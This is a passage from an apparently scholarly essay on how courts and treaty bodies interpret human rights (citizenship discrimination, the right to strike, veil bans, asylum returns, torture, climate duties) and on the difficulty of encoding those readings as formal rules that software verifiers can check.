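In June 2017 the United Arab Emirates barred Qatari nationals from entering, among other measures. Qatar complained under the convention against racial discrimination, which covers distinctions based on "national or ethnic origin". In 2004 the convention's committee had stated that treating people differently because of their citizenship is discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. Qatar took the dispute to the committee and, in parallel, to the International Court of Justice (*Qatar v. United Arab Emirates*), as Stanculescu recounts in *Nationality vs. National Origin*. The committee accepted jurisdiction. The Emirates argued before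 the Court that the committee's only support for its reading was its own constant practice.

In *Application of the CERD* (2021), the International Court of Justice held by 11 votes to six that "national origin" does not include current nationality, which ended Qatar's case. The judges dealt with the committee's position only briefly. They repeated the "great weight" formula, wrote that they had carefully considered the committee's position, and referred back to the conclusion they had drawn from the text, but never said where the committee had gone wrong. A standard that lets a court reach the opposite answer without rebutting the committee is weak, and the phrase "great weight" probably leads people to expect more deference than the standard requires.

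### The right to strike

The Court returned to the question on 21 May 2026, in an advisory opinion for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and workers all have a vote. The dispute was about Convention No. 87 of 1948, on freedom of association, which does not contain the word "strike". The convention has 158 ratifications, according to *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards* (Novitz and Hendy, 2026).

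The ILO's supervisory bodies gradually read a right to strike into its Convention on freedom of association. In 1959 the Committee of Experts thought that banning strikes "may run counter" to the Convention. By 1983 it considered a general ban incompatible with the principles of freedom of association, and in 1992 it stated that the right of unions to organise their activities "includes recourse to strikes". A second body, the Committee on Freedom of Association, for a time held that the Convention did not deal with strikes at all. The employers' representatives disputed both the right-to-strike reading and the authority of the bodies that had adopted it.

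In *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the International Court of Justice found by ten votes to four that the Convention protects the right to strike. The judges started from the text and thought the ordinary meaning of "activities" wide enough to include a strike. They then asked whether the states had come to agree on this reading. A significant majority had accepted it, but some had clearly opposed it, which ruled out an agreement. Wolters Kluwer's *The Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* lists Bangladesh, Belize, Costa Rica, Japan, Panama and Switzerland among the opponents.

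The judges then turned to the supervisory bodies' statements, which they used to confirm the result they had already reached. They gave the statements "great weight", but as a *supplementary means of interpretation*, the same category as a treaty's drafting records. They again reserved their freedom to disagree with the bodies.

Some judges objected even to this. *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (Emtseva, Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) describes the split. Judge Tomka, who dissented, thought that states had contested the supervisory bodies' position too persistently for anyone to treat it as authoritative. Judge Bhandari voted with the majority but would have given the statements only "due weight", assessed case by case. He reasoned that the "great weight" formula was made for expert human rights committees, whereas interested parties partly run the ILO's system. Judge Tladi doubted whether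 the Court should have categorised such statements at all. Outside the Court, Pradhan, in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?* (2026), agrees with the outcome but wants reasoning that respects state consent more closely, while Novitz and Hendy are surprised only that the vote was not unanimous.

An engineer would get little from this opinion, because the International Court of Justice expressly said that it was not determining the content or scope of the right to strike or the conditions for exercising it. The opinion therefore leaves open whether a compulsory notice period or a ban on strikes in hospitals is compatible with the Convention. The ILO's supervisory bodies will presumably go on answering such questions. The opinion is not binding, and the ILO's Governing Body was due to discuss in November 2026 what to do about it.

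The judges also mentioned, almost in passing, a change in the Human Rights Committee's position that no general comment had announced. In 1986 the Committee rejected a complaint from public employees in Alberta, holding that the Covenant's freedom of association does not include a right to strike. The judges noted that it has taken the opposite view for more than 25 years, and cited its remarks on reports from Chile, Lithuania, Estonia and the Dominican Republic. Someone who tracked only general comments and decided complaints could easily have missed the change.

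### The full-face veil in France

In the cases so far, the interpreters disagreed one after another, or one of them had the final say. On France's 2010 ban on covering one's face in public, two bodies gave opposite answers within four years of each other, and neither outranks the other. The penalty is a fine of up to €150, a compulsory citizenship course, or both.

In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), a young French Muslim woman who wore the full-face veil by choice challenged the ban before the European Court. The Grand Chamber did not accept that the ban served gender equality or human dignity, and it considered a blanket ban disproportionate as a public safety measure. But it accepted that the face plays an important part in social interaction, and that France could protect the conditions of "living together" as part of the rights and freedoms of others. It gave France a wide margin of appreciation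 and found, by 15 votes to two, no violation of the freedom of religion.

French courts convicted Sonia Yaker for wearing a niqab in the street and fined her €150. In *Yaker v. France* (2018), the Human Rights Committee found that this violated her freedom of religion and her right to equal protection. It called France's aim of "living together" very vague and abstract. The Committee said that France had not identified any fundamental right of other people that the veil affected, and that nobody has a right under the Covenant not to be disturbed by it. It also said that France had not shown why safety required a general ban when officials could ask a woman to show her face for an identity check.

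The European Convention allows limits on religious practice to protect "the rights and freedoms of others", while the Covenant's nearly identical clause refers to others' "fundamental rights and freedoms". The word "fundamental" gave the Committee some textual support for departing from the European Court. It can't explain the whole difference, because the Court also deferred to the French parliament in a way that the Committee did not.

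For software that prepares penalty notices for the French police, let $E$ be the set of behaviours allowed under the European Court's reading, and $H$ the set allowed under the Committee's. Preparing Yaker's fine is in $E$ but not in $H$. A developer could pick one reading, which would make the proof simple, but the choice would be political. Or the specification could satisfy both readings by accepting only behaviour in $E \cap H$, so that the software never prepares such a fine.

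This second option works here because the Court held only that France *may* ban the veil. If the Court had held that passers-by have a right to see one another's faces, and that France must enforce it, one reading would require the fine and the other would forbid it. No system could satisfy both, so a verifier would correctly reject every candidate. Even when a system can satisfy both readings, requiring it to do so means following whichever body is stricter on each point. Here, the French police would get software that does not apply a valid statute upheld by the European Court.

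A developer could also keep two specifications, each labelled with its interpreter and date, and use the verifier to seek a separate certificate for each. This would at least make the disagreement explicit. Someone would still have to decide which certificate the software needs before anyone uses it, and the verifier can't make that decision because it depends on which interpreter to follow.

### Should AI be left to the interpreters?

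Shany, who helped write General Comment 36, has since argued for relying less on interpretation to address AI. In his white paper *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* (2025), he warns against "over-reliance on dynamic interpretation" (another term for evolutive interpretation) of existing treaties by courts and expert bodies. He also worries about overloading rights that were created for very different purposes, and notes that existing documents on AI mostly offer either general principles or detailed technical rules, with little in between. He therefore proposes an international AI bill of human rights with seven principles, which states and others would develop at first through informal, non-binding instruments. He is aware that many human rights lawyers dislike creating new rights because they fear "rights inflation".

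General Comment 36 provides some evidence for his view. In a paragraph on autonomous weapons, the Committee says that nobody should develop or operate them unless it is established that their use conforms with Article 6, the right to life, and other international law. As a specification this is close to circular, because it requires designers to comply with the right to life without defining what compliance would involve for such a weapon. The Committee was extending an article from 1966 to machines its drafters had never thought about, and it did not produce a usable rule.

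But a new bill would need interpreters too. *Is it time to reconsider our human rights*, a shorter piece by Shany, lists the seven rights, which include "meaningful, understandable explanations" of AI's part in decisions and a right to opt out of fully automated decisions "when important issues are at stake". "Meaningful" and "important" are as open to interpretation as "degrading". Someone would have to say what they require of a benefits office or a hospital, and the answer would change as the technology did. A non-binding bill would not by itself give any court or committee that job, whereas a general comment at least interprets a treaty that about 175 states have ratified.

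Shany's proposal is more convincing as a way to give interpreters a better starting point. A text that named automated decisions and specified who must explain them to whom would leave a committee with much less to fill in than the 1966 Covenant does, though the committee would still have to fill gaps once a hard case arose.

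## Writing a right as rules a machine can check

Once a developer has chosen which court or committee to follow, somebody has to write its reading of a right as rules that a machine can check. The result is called an *encoding*. Programmers have encoded statutes since the 1980s, and one group has encoded an article of the European Convention, so people know fairly well which parts are easy and which are hard.

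### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without help from a lawyer. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) describe the result in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. They chose this Act partly because it was too new to have any case law.

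The smallest parts of an encoding are *predicates*, statements with gaps such as "x was born in the U.K.", which are true or false once somebody fills the gaps. A *rule* connects a conclusion to the conditions for it. Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or settled in the country. Slightly simplified, with $y$ for the date of birth:

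$$\mathrm{Citizen}(x) \Leftarrow \mathrm{BornInUK}(x,y) \land \mathrm{AfterCommencement}(y) \land \mathrm{QualifyingParent}(x,y)$$

Further rules define a qualifying parent and "settled", and so on down to predicates that no rule defines. These are the *inputs*, which someone outside the program has to supply. Sadri and her colleagues had the user type in most of them, such as Peter's date of birth and whether he had ever renounced his citizenship. Some inputs needed an expert, such as whether someone had the right of abode under an earlier immigration act.

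Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. Prolog, the logic-based programming language the team used, handles exceptions by *negation as failure*. If the program tries and fails to prove that a person falls under an exception, it treats the exception as not applying. This is reasonable only where missing information is a good reason to assume "no".

A program that treats a failure to prove something as proof that it is false can wrongly deny citizenship to abandoned babies. Section 1(2) of the Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom has a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". When nobody knows who the parents are, the program can't prove that either of them qualifies, so it concludes that neither does, and the baby loses the citizenship that Parliament meant to give. The team avoided this by having the program ask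 the user directly whether it has been shown that neither parent qualifies. They also noticed that the Act has no provision for an abandoned baby whose foreign parents are found later.

Sergot and his co-authors wrote the rules by trial and error. A late section of the Act allows parents to make a child legitimate by marrying after the birth, so whether a man counts as the father can depend on the date. They had to change every rule that mentioned parents. They compared their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory, and wrote that mathematicians can derive theorems rigorously from axioms but have no equally rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves. They were describing the gap between verification and validation, 38 years before the proposal for guaranteed safe AI.

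By December 1983, about 150 rules on acquiring citizenship were running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The team estimated that the whole Act would take about 500 rules.

### Where the vague words go

The Act also leaves phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English" undefined. Sergot and colleagues assumed that these conditions were always met and stated that assumption in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." This is a sensible way to treat a vague condition, but the person who asked must still answer the difficult question of whether Peter is of good character.

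The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term *open texture* in 1945. He argued that however carefully we define "cat", the definition won't settle what to call an animal that looks exactly like a cat and then grows to a gigantic size, because nobody thought to exclude such a creature. Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness because a word can be perfectly clear in every case anyone has met and still be unclear in the next one.

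H. L. A. Hart brought the idea of open texture into legal philosophy in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates. *Metis AI* (2026), which treats open texture as one thing that makes a task hard for AI, quotes Hart's names for the clear and doubtful cases, the "core of settled meaning" and the "penumbra of doubt". Lawmakers often create the penumbra on purpose. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that they use words like "reasonable" and "fair" to give judges discretion, and argues that nobody can break such words down into well-defined factors.

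That is a little too strong, because an encoder can define "fair" by several narrower conditions, and define those in turn. But each chain of definitions ends in an input, a yes-or-no question for a person to answer, and any remaining open texture is in that question. The program represents "born in the U.K." and "of good character" as one bit each, so the formula does not show which of them people would argue about. Waismann's cases are worse, since the program includes no question about the thing that turns out to matter.

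### The right to a fair trial as 35 questions

*Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) encodes Article 6 of the Convention, the right to a fair trial. The encoding is based on the Court's guides to the article, and Dzehtsiarou, the scholar of European consensus, advised on the work.

The model is a tree. Five issues, joined by AND, sit directly below the verdict: the applicant is a victim, the application is admissible, the case was fair and public, the applicant was presumed innocent, and the applicant had the minimum rights of defence. "Fair and public" requires a reasonable length, an independent and impartial court, a public hearing, equality of arms (a fair balance between the two sides), access to a court, and legal certainty. The bottom level consists of 35 questions, whose answers the model takes as given. Some are close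 to plain fact, such as whether the authorities informed the applicant in the correct language, but others are what lawyers argue about in Strasbourg, such as "Was the case conducted in a reasonable time?" and "Was there equality of arms?"

The researchers tested the model on 10 cases they had used for an earlier version and 30 new ones, half of which the Court had decided for the applicant. They report 97 per cent accuracy, with one error among the new cases.

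To get that figure, the researchers read each judgment and entered the answers to the 35 questions by hand. The Court had already decided whether the proceedings took too long, so the program was combining the Court's own answers. Its accuracy shows that the tree combines answers much as the Court does, but not how the program would do on a case that no judge has decided. The researchers make the same criticism of machine-learning systems that take their facts from finished judgments.

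The single error also came from an input. In *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, the researchers entered the wrong answer about whether the government had caused unreasonable delay. With the correct answer, the model would have produced the right result. The researchers acknowledge that the model includes no guidance on how to answer its questions.

High accuracy on 40 cases can also hide mistakes in branches that few cases reach. Let $g$ mean that there is a good reason to keep the public out, $h$ that the hearing was public, and $p$ that the court announced its judgment publicly. The condition for a properly public trial, as the paper prints it, amounts to:

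$$(\neg g \land h \land p) \lor (g \land \neg h \land \neg p)$$

Suppose a court hears a case behind closed doors to protect a child and then announces its judgment in public. Article 6 expressly allows this. Courts may exclude the public from a trial for such reasons but must pronounce judgment publicly. In the formula, $g$ and $p$ are true and $h$ is false, so both halves fail and the model finds a violation. The running program may not contain this error, and a lawyer using the tool for advice would probably notice it anyway. The error would be much more serious in a formal specification, because a verifier would certify systems against the formula exactly as written.

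Atkinson, Collenette and Bench-Capon admit that the original questions demanded a good deal of knowledge and experience of the Convention. Their second tool deals with a more formal part of the Court's work, helping people judge whether an application is admissible. About 90 per cent of applications fail this test. Many of the tool's questions are easy, such as whether the applicant has signed page 13 of the form, but users also have to say whether a national court's assessment of the evidence was "grossly inadequate". Fourteen lawyers who work with the Court tried the web version, and almost all of them found it useful.

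### What language models have added

Writing rules by hand is slow, and much of the work of 2025 and 2026 uses language models to speed it up. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) applies them to the US tax code to find provisions that contradict each other. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses them to translate legal text into a logic of duties and permissions in which one rule can override another. The inputs are a harder problem than writing the rules, and progress on them depends a lot on what the legal system provides.

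Chinese criminal law, for example, refers to drugs in a "relatively large quantity". *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) encodes an official interpretation under which, for drugs such as MDMA, this means more than 20 grams but less than 100. The defendant in its worked example handed over 10 grams, so the program only has to compare two numbers. This works because somebody with authority had published a threshold for the vague phrase. The European Court occasionally sets a number too. In *Muršić v. Croatia* (2016), the Grand Chamber held that less than three square metres of floor space per prisoner in a shared cell creates a strong presumption of a violation of Article 3. But a government can rebut that presumption, and the Court has given no number for most of what "degrading" covers.

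Where there is no threshold, researchers have tried to learn from decided cases. *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025) has a language model collect judges' reasons for deciding whether a vague term such as "dwelling" applied, and then write an interpretation based on many rulings. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, had people label judgments so that machine-learning systems could learn to supply the factors in a model like the one of Article 6. A network that supplied these factors would save a great deal of labour, but it would also hide how it interpreted the right. Other researchers use no rules and have a model forecast the judgment, as *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) does with 30 recent cases on freedom of expression.

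The more modest idea in *Closing the Loop* (2026) is probably the most useful one for human rights. The paper separates rules that a machine can compute, such as deadlines, taxes and eligibility, from open-textured analysis, such as deciding whether a measure is proportionate. It suggests that a machine could check some formal marks of quality even in open-textured analysis. If a judge has to balance several rights, a program can check that the judgment discusses each one, although it can't tell whether the judge balanced them correctly.

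### The return rule

Mr Ilias and Mr Ahmed, both from Bangladesh, travelled through Serbia to the Hungarian border and asked for asylum there in September 2015. Two months earlier, Hungary had reversed its position and put Serbia on a list of safe third countries. Officials therefore declared both claims inadmissible, without considering what the men might face in Bangladesh, and sent them back to Serbia.

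In *Ilias and Ahmed v. Hungary* (2019), the Grand Chamber held that Hungary had violated Article 3. Paragraph 134 sets out two duties. Before removing an asylum-seeker to a third country without examining the claim, a state must thoroughly examine whether there is a real risk that the person will be denied access there to an adequate asylum procedure. An adequate procedure protects people against *refoulement*, being sent on to a country where they are in danger. If the guarantees turn out to be insufficient, the state must not remove the person.

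The two duties together give the *return rule*: if a state returns an asylum-seeker to country $c$ without examining the claim, it must first have assessed that $c$ gives access to an adequate asylum procedure. It is a fair test of encoding because few statements by the Court look so much like a rule already. (European Law Blog reports that since 24 November 2026 the Court no longer applies it to returns to a country that uses migrants to destabilise its neighbour.) For every person $x$, country $c$ and time $t$, the rule of 2019 becomes:

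$$\begin{aligned}&\mathrm{Returned}(x,c,t) \land \mathrm{Seeker}(x,t) \land \mathrm{Third}(x,c) \land \neg\mathrm{Examined}(x,t)\\ &\quad\Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Assessed}(c,t) \land \mathrm{Access}(x,c,t) \land \mathrm{Adequate}(c,t)\end{aligned}$$

| Predicate | Meaning | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Returned | The state removes $x$ to $c$ at time $t$ | Prediction by the world model, if the system only proposes returns |
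| Seeker | By time $t$, $x$ has asked the state for asylum | Fact |
| Third | $c$ is not the country that $x$ fled | Fact |
| Examined | By time $t$, the state has decided the claim on its merits | Fact |
| Assessed | Before $t$, the state has thoroughly assessed the asylum system of $c$ | Legal judgement, because of "thoroughly" |
| Access | $c$ will admit $x$ and let $x$ make a claim | Prediction by the world model |
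| Adequate | The procedure in $c$ protects people against refoulement | Legal judgement |

A cautious engineer can avoid the first prediction by treating every proposed return as if the state will carry it out, but Access still requires a prediction. Suppose the world model gives a probability that $c$ will turn the person away, and the system counts Access as true when that probability is below 5 per cent. At a risk just under that limit, about 50 of every 1,000 people returned would never get to make a claim. The Court's phrase is "real risk", and the judgment gives no number for it, so whoever picks 5 per cent is interpreting Article 3.

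The formula contains no predicate for danger in the home country. Hungary had argued that the duty did not arise because the men were economic migrants who faced no danger in Bangladesh. The Court replied that nobody can know whether a person faces danger before the claim is examined, and that a later finding of no danger does not excuse the state. Adding "and $x$ is a genuine refugee" to the first line, even as a clarification, would encode Hungary's reading, which the Court rejected.

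The encoder must also decide how to treat a missing input. The Court held that a state can't assume that the other country will treat people properly and must first check how its officials apply asylum law in practice. So Access and Adequate have to count as false until someone shows otherwise. A list of safe countries reverses that default. The Court allows such lists, but only if an analysis of each country's asylum system supports them from the outset.

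### One file, two officials

In an invented case, a woman from Afghanistan crosses from country K into a European state and asks for asylum. The migration office uses an AI system that reads each new file and either proposes a return or passes the file on for a full examination. In her file, Seeker and Third are true and Examined is false. The office finished a long report on K four months ago, so an official has marked Assessed as true. The world model estimates a 2 per cent chance that K will turn her away, so Access is also true.

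The result now depends on the value entered for Adequate. One official reads K's asylum act, finds that it provides for an interview, a written decision and an appeal, and enters "true". The system proposes to return the applicant. A second official looks at the practice in K, where caseworkers decide most claims within a day and without an interpreter, and no appeal has succeeded in three years. This official enters "false", and the system sends the same file for a full examination.

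The office also holds a certificate proving that, for every possible file, the system proposes a return without a full examination only if Assessed, Access and Adequate are all marked as true. This rules out a system that skips the check when the office is busy, or that has learned to ignore it for certain nationalities.

But the certificate is equally valid for both officials. The proof never uses the meaning of "adequate", so it holds whichever countries count as adequate. If a minister told staff to enter "true" for every country, the system would still satisfy its specification and nobody would need to redo the proof. Under the 2019 reading, the second official is clearly closer to the law, because the Court requires states to look at practice as well as legislation, but either official's answer satisfies the formula.

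The encoder could define an adequate procedure in more detail, as one with an interview, an interpreter, an effective appeal, and no removal before a final decision. If each condition referred to what happens in practice, the first official could no longer rely on K's asylum act alone. "Effective" would still be open to interpretation, and K might fail people in ways the four conditions don't cover. The longer definition would also write more of one court's views at one date into the specification.

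For Assessed, the encoder could borrow the idea from *Closing the Loop* and check how the state made its assessment. The judgment sets out most of what to check. The assessment must be up to date, and the authorities must carry it out on their own initiative and seek out generally available information, notably from the UN refugee agency, the Council of Europe and the EU. The asylum-seeker must also have a sufficient opportunity to show that the country is not safe in his or her case. A program could confirm much of this from dates, sources and interview records.

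A program that only looked for citations could not confirm that the officials drew a sensible conclusion from what they had read. It would have passed the second Hungarian decision in the case of Mr Ilias and Mr Ahmed, which referred to three reports on Serbia. The applicants complained that the decision's conclusions were at odds with the reports' findings.

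## What a new reading does to an encoded rule

In a later judgment, the Court could raise its standard for an "adequate" asylum procedure, drop one of the return rule's conditions, or require officials to check something that has no predicate in the formula. Each would be a new reading of Article 3, but some would take much more work to encode than others.

The easiest edit is to change a number, such as the 5 per cent limit on the risk that a country will turn someone away. An engineer can also redefine a predicate or delete a clause, which is one of the conditions or exceptions joined by "and" or "or". These three edits use only symbols already in the specification. Logicians call the full list of those symbols its *signature*. If a new reading concerns something outside the signature, an engineer has to add a symbol for it before anyone can write the new rule, and the world model may need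 a matching quantity as well.

### A threshold moves

French police held Ahmed Selmouni in November 1991 on suspicion of drug trafficking. Over several days of questioning, officers beat him until the marks covered almost all of his body. They also dragged him by the hair, urinated over him and threatened him with a blowlamp and a syringe. The French government cited earlier judgments to argue that this was not torture. In the *Case of Selmouni v. France* (1999), the Grand Chamber held that it was torture.

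Article 3 forbids both torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, but the Court reserves the word "torture", with its special stigma, for deliberate treatment that causes very serious and cruel suffering. The judges worked through the definition in the UN Convention against Torture. The officers had acted intentionally, they wanted a confession, and they were public officials. The remaining question was whether the pain was "severe". Let $s(a)$ be the severity of an act $a$ in its circumstances, and $\theta$ the level at which the Court calls it torture:

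$$\mathrm{Torture}(a) \Leftrightarrow \mathrm{Intended}(a) \land \mathrm{Purpose}(a) \land \mathrm{Official}(a) \land s(a) \ge \theta$$

The judges then wrote that acts the Court had once classed as inhuman and degrading "could be classified differently in future", because the standard of protection was rising. The formula needs only one change, which is to replace $\theta$ with a lower number $\theta'$.

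Nobody knows the value of $\theta'$. The European Court of Human Rights has no scale of severity. It treats severity as relative, depending on how long the treatment lasted, its effects on body and mind, and sometimes the victim's sex, age and health. An encoder would have to invent a scale and fit it to decided cases, which supply only inequalities. In 1978 the Court ruled on five interrogation techniques that British forces used in Northern Ireland in 1971: hooding, wall-standing, noise, and deprivation of sleep and of food and drink. It found them inhuman and degrading but not torture, so their severity was below $\theta$. The 1999 judgment shows that Selmouni's treatment was at or above $\theta'$. Neither judgment shows which side of $\theta'$ the five techniques are on. O'Leary (2025), who sat on the Court, quotes the British judge Lord Bingham, who thought in 2006, in light of *Selmouni*,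 that the 1971 conduct might well now be classed as torture. This is an informed guess about an inequality, which doesn't give a verifier the value it needs.

How much the change matters depends on how the specification uses the word "torture". If it forbids everything that Article 3 covers, moving an act from "inhuman" to "torture" has no effect, because the act was already forbidden. But a system that sorts complaints against the police and sends only allegations of torture to a senior prosecutor would misroute some complaints after 1999.

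Article 3 also has a lower threshold, the minimum severity for any violation. When this threshold falls, conduct that used to be lawful becomes forbidden, as birching did in *Tyrer*. An engineer can prepare for this by proving more than the rule requires. If the limit is 5 on some scale and the engineer proves that the system never exceeds 3, the proof still suffices when the limit drops to 4.

### An exception stops applying

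Article 2 protects the right to life but makes an exception for "the execution of a sentence of a court" where the law provides for the death penalty. Its second paragraph separately allows force that is absolutely necessary, for example to defend someone from violence. With Killed for a killing by the state, Sentence for a lawful execution and Force for the cases in the second paragraph, an exact encoding of the text is:

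$$\mathrm{Killed}(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Sentence}(x) \lor \mathrm{Force}(x)$$

International standards still allowed the death penalty when states drafted the exception for it in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They later adopted two treaties against it, Protocol No. 6 of 1983, which has an exception for wartime, and Protocol No. 13 of 2002, which has none. Each binds only the states that ratify it, and neither deletes the exception from Article 2. McBride, in *Compendium of Case Law of the European Court of Human Rights*, points out that the Court has never had to consider an actual or even a probable execution by a member state. The question has mostly come up when a government wanted to send someone to a country that might execute them.

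In *Soering v. the United Kingdom* (1989), that country was the United States. The Court accepted that states could remove the exception through their practice if they all abolished the death penalty. But Protocol No. 6 showed that they had chosen to do it by formal amendment, with each state free to decide when to join, so the exception stood. The Court added that Article 3 could not forbid the death penalty in general, since this would nullify the clear wording of Article 2. Soering won only because of the conditions and the long wait he would have faced on death row.

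*Öcalan v. Turkey* (2005) concerned the leader of a Kurdish armed movement whom a Turkish court had sentenced to death. By then, 43 of 44 states had abolished the death penalty in law, and the last, Russia, had stopped executions. The Grand Chamber agreed that one could now say Article 2 no longer permitted capital punishment in peacetime, but it declined to reach a firm conclusion, partly because 16 states had not ratified Protocol No. 13. It ruled only that a death sentence after an unfair trial violates the Convention. Judge Garlicki thought this too timid. In his view, nobody still disputed that the exception for the death penalty was obsolete, and the only open question was who had the power to declare it so, which he thought the Court did.

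The Court went further in *Al-Saadoon and Mufdhi v. the United Kingdom* (2010), about two Iraqis whom British forces had handed to an Iraqi tribunal on charges of murdering British soldiers. By then 42 states had ratified Protocol No. 13 and only Azerbaijan and Russia had not signed it. This, with the states' practice, was strong evidence that they had amended Article 2, whose wording therefore no longer stopped the judges from treating the death penalty as inhuman or degrading under Article 3. They found a violation of Article 3 and left Article 2 undecided. The encoded rule becomes:

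$$\mathrm{Killed}(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Force}(x)$$

The repair deletes one clause, which makes the rule stricter. Some systems that satisfy the old rule violate the new one, so a certificate for the old rule doesn't prove that a system complies with the new one.

The date of the deletion is harder to settle. The exception was good law in 1989, doubtful in 2005 and very probably no longer valid by 2010, yet the treaty still contains it and the Court has never formally struck it out. An engineer writing a formula has to either include the exception or leave it out, even while its status is in doubt. Encoding the protocols as well would have given the right answer for Britain, which has been bound by Protocol No. 13 since February 2004, but not for Azerbaijan.

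Deleting the exception from Article 2 also affects Article 3, because the exception limited what "inhuman" could mean there. Somebody has to redefine that predicate too, but nothing in the encoding of Article 2 shows that this is needed. The system most likely to need the second edit is one that proposes extraditions or deportations. Its specification is probably based on Article 3 and may never mention Article 2.

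### Conduct moves under another article

The two *Bayatyan* judgments, on the Armenian conscientious objector, depended on how the Court read a phrase in Article 4. That article bans forced labour but excludes from its definition military service and the civilian service of conscientious objectors "in countries where they are recognised". The old reading relied on these words to let each state decide whether to recognise objectors. In 2011 the Grand Chamber held that the phrase only helps to explain what forced labour is and does not limit Article 9, so refusing to serve could now count as exercising a religious freedom.

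The conscription office's specification, that the system never refers a case in $P$ to the prosecutor, survives the new reading word for word. Only the definition of $P$, the set of refusals that Article 9 protects, changes:

$$\text{2009:}\quad P(x) \Leftrightarrow \mathrm{false}$$

$$\text{2011:}\quad P(x) \Leftrightarrow \mathrm{Refuses}(x) \land \mathrm{Serious}(x) \land \neg\mathrm{Justified}(x)$$

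"Serious" means that the man's conviction against military service is sufficiently serious and cogent. The rule includes "Justified" because Article 9 is a qualified right, so a state can still try to defend the punishment. When a new reading places conduct under a different article, that article's whole test applies.

An engineer who had already encoded all of Article 9 would only have to change one line. The Court asks the same questions about religious dress or worship, so the predicates would already exist and the engineer would only have to connect them to military service. Someone who had built just the conscription system would have much more to do. With $P$ empty, a sensible programmer would have removed the condition, and the office would not ask on its form what a man believes, since the answer could not affect his case. After July 2011 the office needs a new form and someone competent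 to judge whether a conviction is serious. The size of the repair therefore depends less on the judgment than on what the first engineer thought was safe to leave out.

### A new claimant and a new duty

A Swiss association of elderly women and four individual women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. On 9 April 2024 the Grand Chamber found a violation of Article 8, on private and family life. The Court had never before held a state responsible for failing to limit climate change. On the same day, it declared two other climate cases inadmissible for reasons unrelated to the substance of the claims, according to *Human Rights and Climate Change* (2024), a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

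The Court changed who may complain. Normally the applicant must be a victim, somebody whom the alleged violation affects personally, because the Convention excludes complaints on behalf of the public at large. In the *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the judges set one test for individuals in climate cases and another for associations. The test for individuals has an especially high threshold, and all four women failed it. The association passed the other test, which lets a suitable body speak for people whom climate change threatens. Software that screens complaints would need this change:

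$$\text{Before:}\quad \mathrm{MayComplain}(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Victim}(x)$$

$$\text{After:}\quad \mathrm{MayComplain}(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Victim}(x) \lor \big(\mathrm{ClimateCase}(x) \land \mathrm{Association}(x) \land \mathrm{Represents}(x)\big)$$

The fair-trial model by Collenette and colleagues requires every applicant to be a victim. A model of Article 8 built the same way would have rejected the association, regardless of how the questions about emissions were answered.

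The judges also found a new duty in Article 8. A state has to adopt rules to limit climate change and apply them in practice. Among other things, the Court looks for a target date for carbon neutrality, for a quantified limit on the emissions that remain until then (a carbon budget, or something equivalent), and for evidence that the state is keeping to its plan. Switzerland had not quantified any such limit. For a state $z$ and a year $t$, there was no rule before. Afterwards there is roughly this one:

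$$\mathrm{Target}(z) \land \mathrm{Budget}(z) \land \mathrm{OnCourse}(z,t)$$

Suppose a ministry uses an AI system to decide on permits for roads and power stations. Under older case-law on Article 8, its specification might limit the noise and fumes that reach people's homes, and its world model would contain houses, distances and pollutant concentrations, but no variable for national emissions. If Article 8 is then read to include a duty to cut those emissions, adding the variable is a large job, because the model has to forecast a whole country's emissions for decades, including those that result from other people's decisions. The verifier also can't check outputs one at a time, because no single permit breaks the rule. Nor can the system meet this duty by doing nothing, as it could with a prohibition.

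Some new symbols are cheap. Lawson points out that the Court also develops its own procedure under the living instrument doctrine, and gives the example of *Mamatkulov and Askarov v. Turkey* (2005). There the Court held that a state violates the Convention if it ignores an *interim measure*, an urgent instruction from the Court while a case is pending, often not to deport the applicant. For the system that proposes returns of asylum-seekers, this means one new fact and one new line:

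$$\mathrm{InterimMeasure}(x,t) \Rightarrow \neg\mathrm{Returned}(x,c,t)$$

A clerk can enter the fact from a letter, but the climate duty takes much more work because the world model has to predict what the new symbols describe.

A missing symbol is also harder to notice than a wrong number. A lawyer reading the specification can see "5 per cent" and object to it, but would have to think of national emissions unprompted to notice that a permit system ignores them. The verifier would not report the omission as an error.

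### Can an abstract rule survive every change?

An engineer tired of repairs might try to write a rule so general that no judgment could ever touch it, such as "do not treat anyone degradingly":

$$\mathrm{Does}(a,x) \Rightarrow \neg\mathrm{Degrading}(a,x)$$

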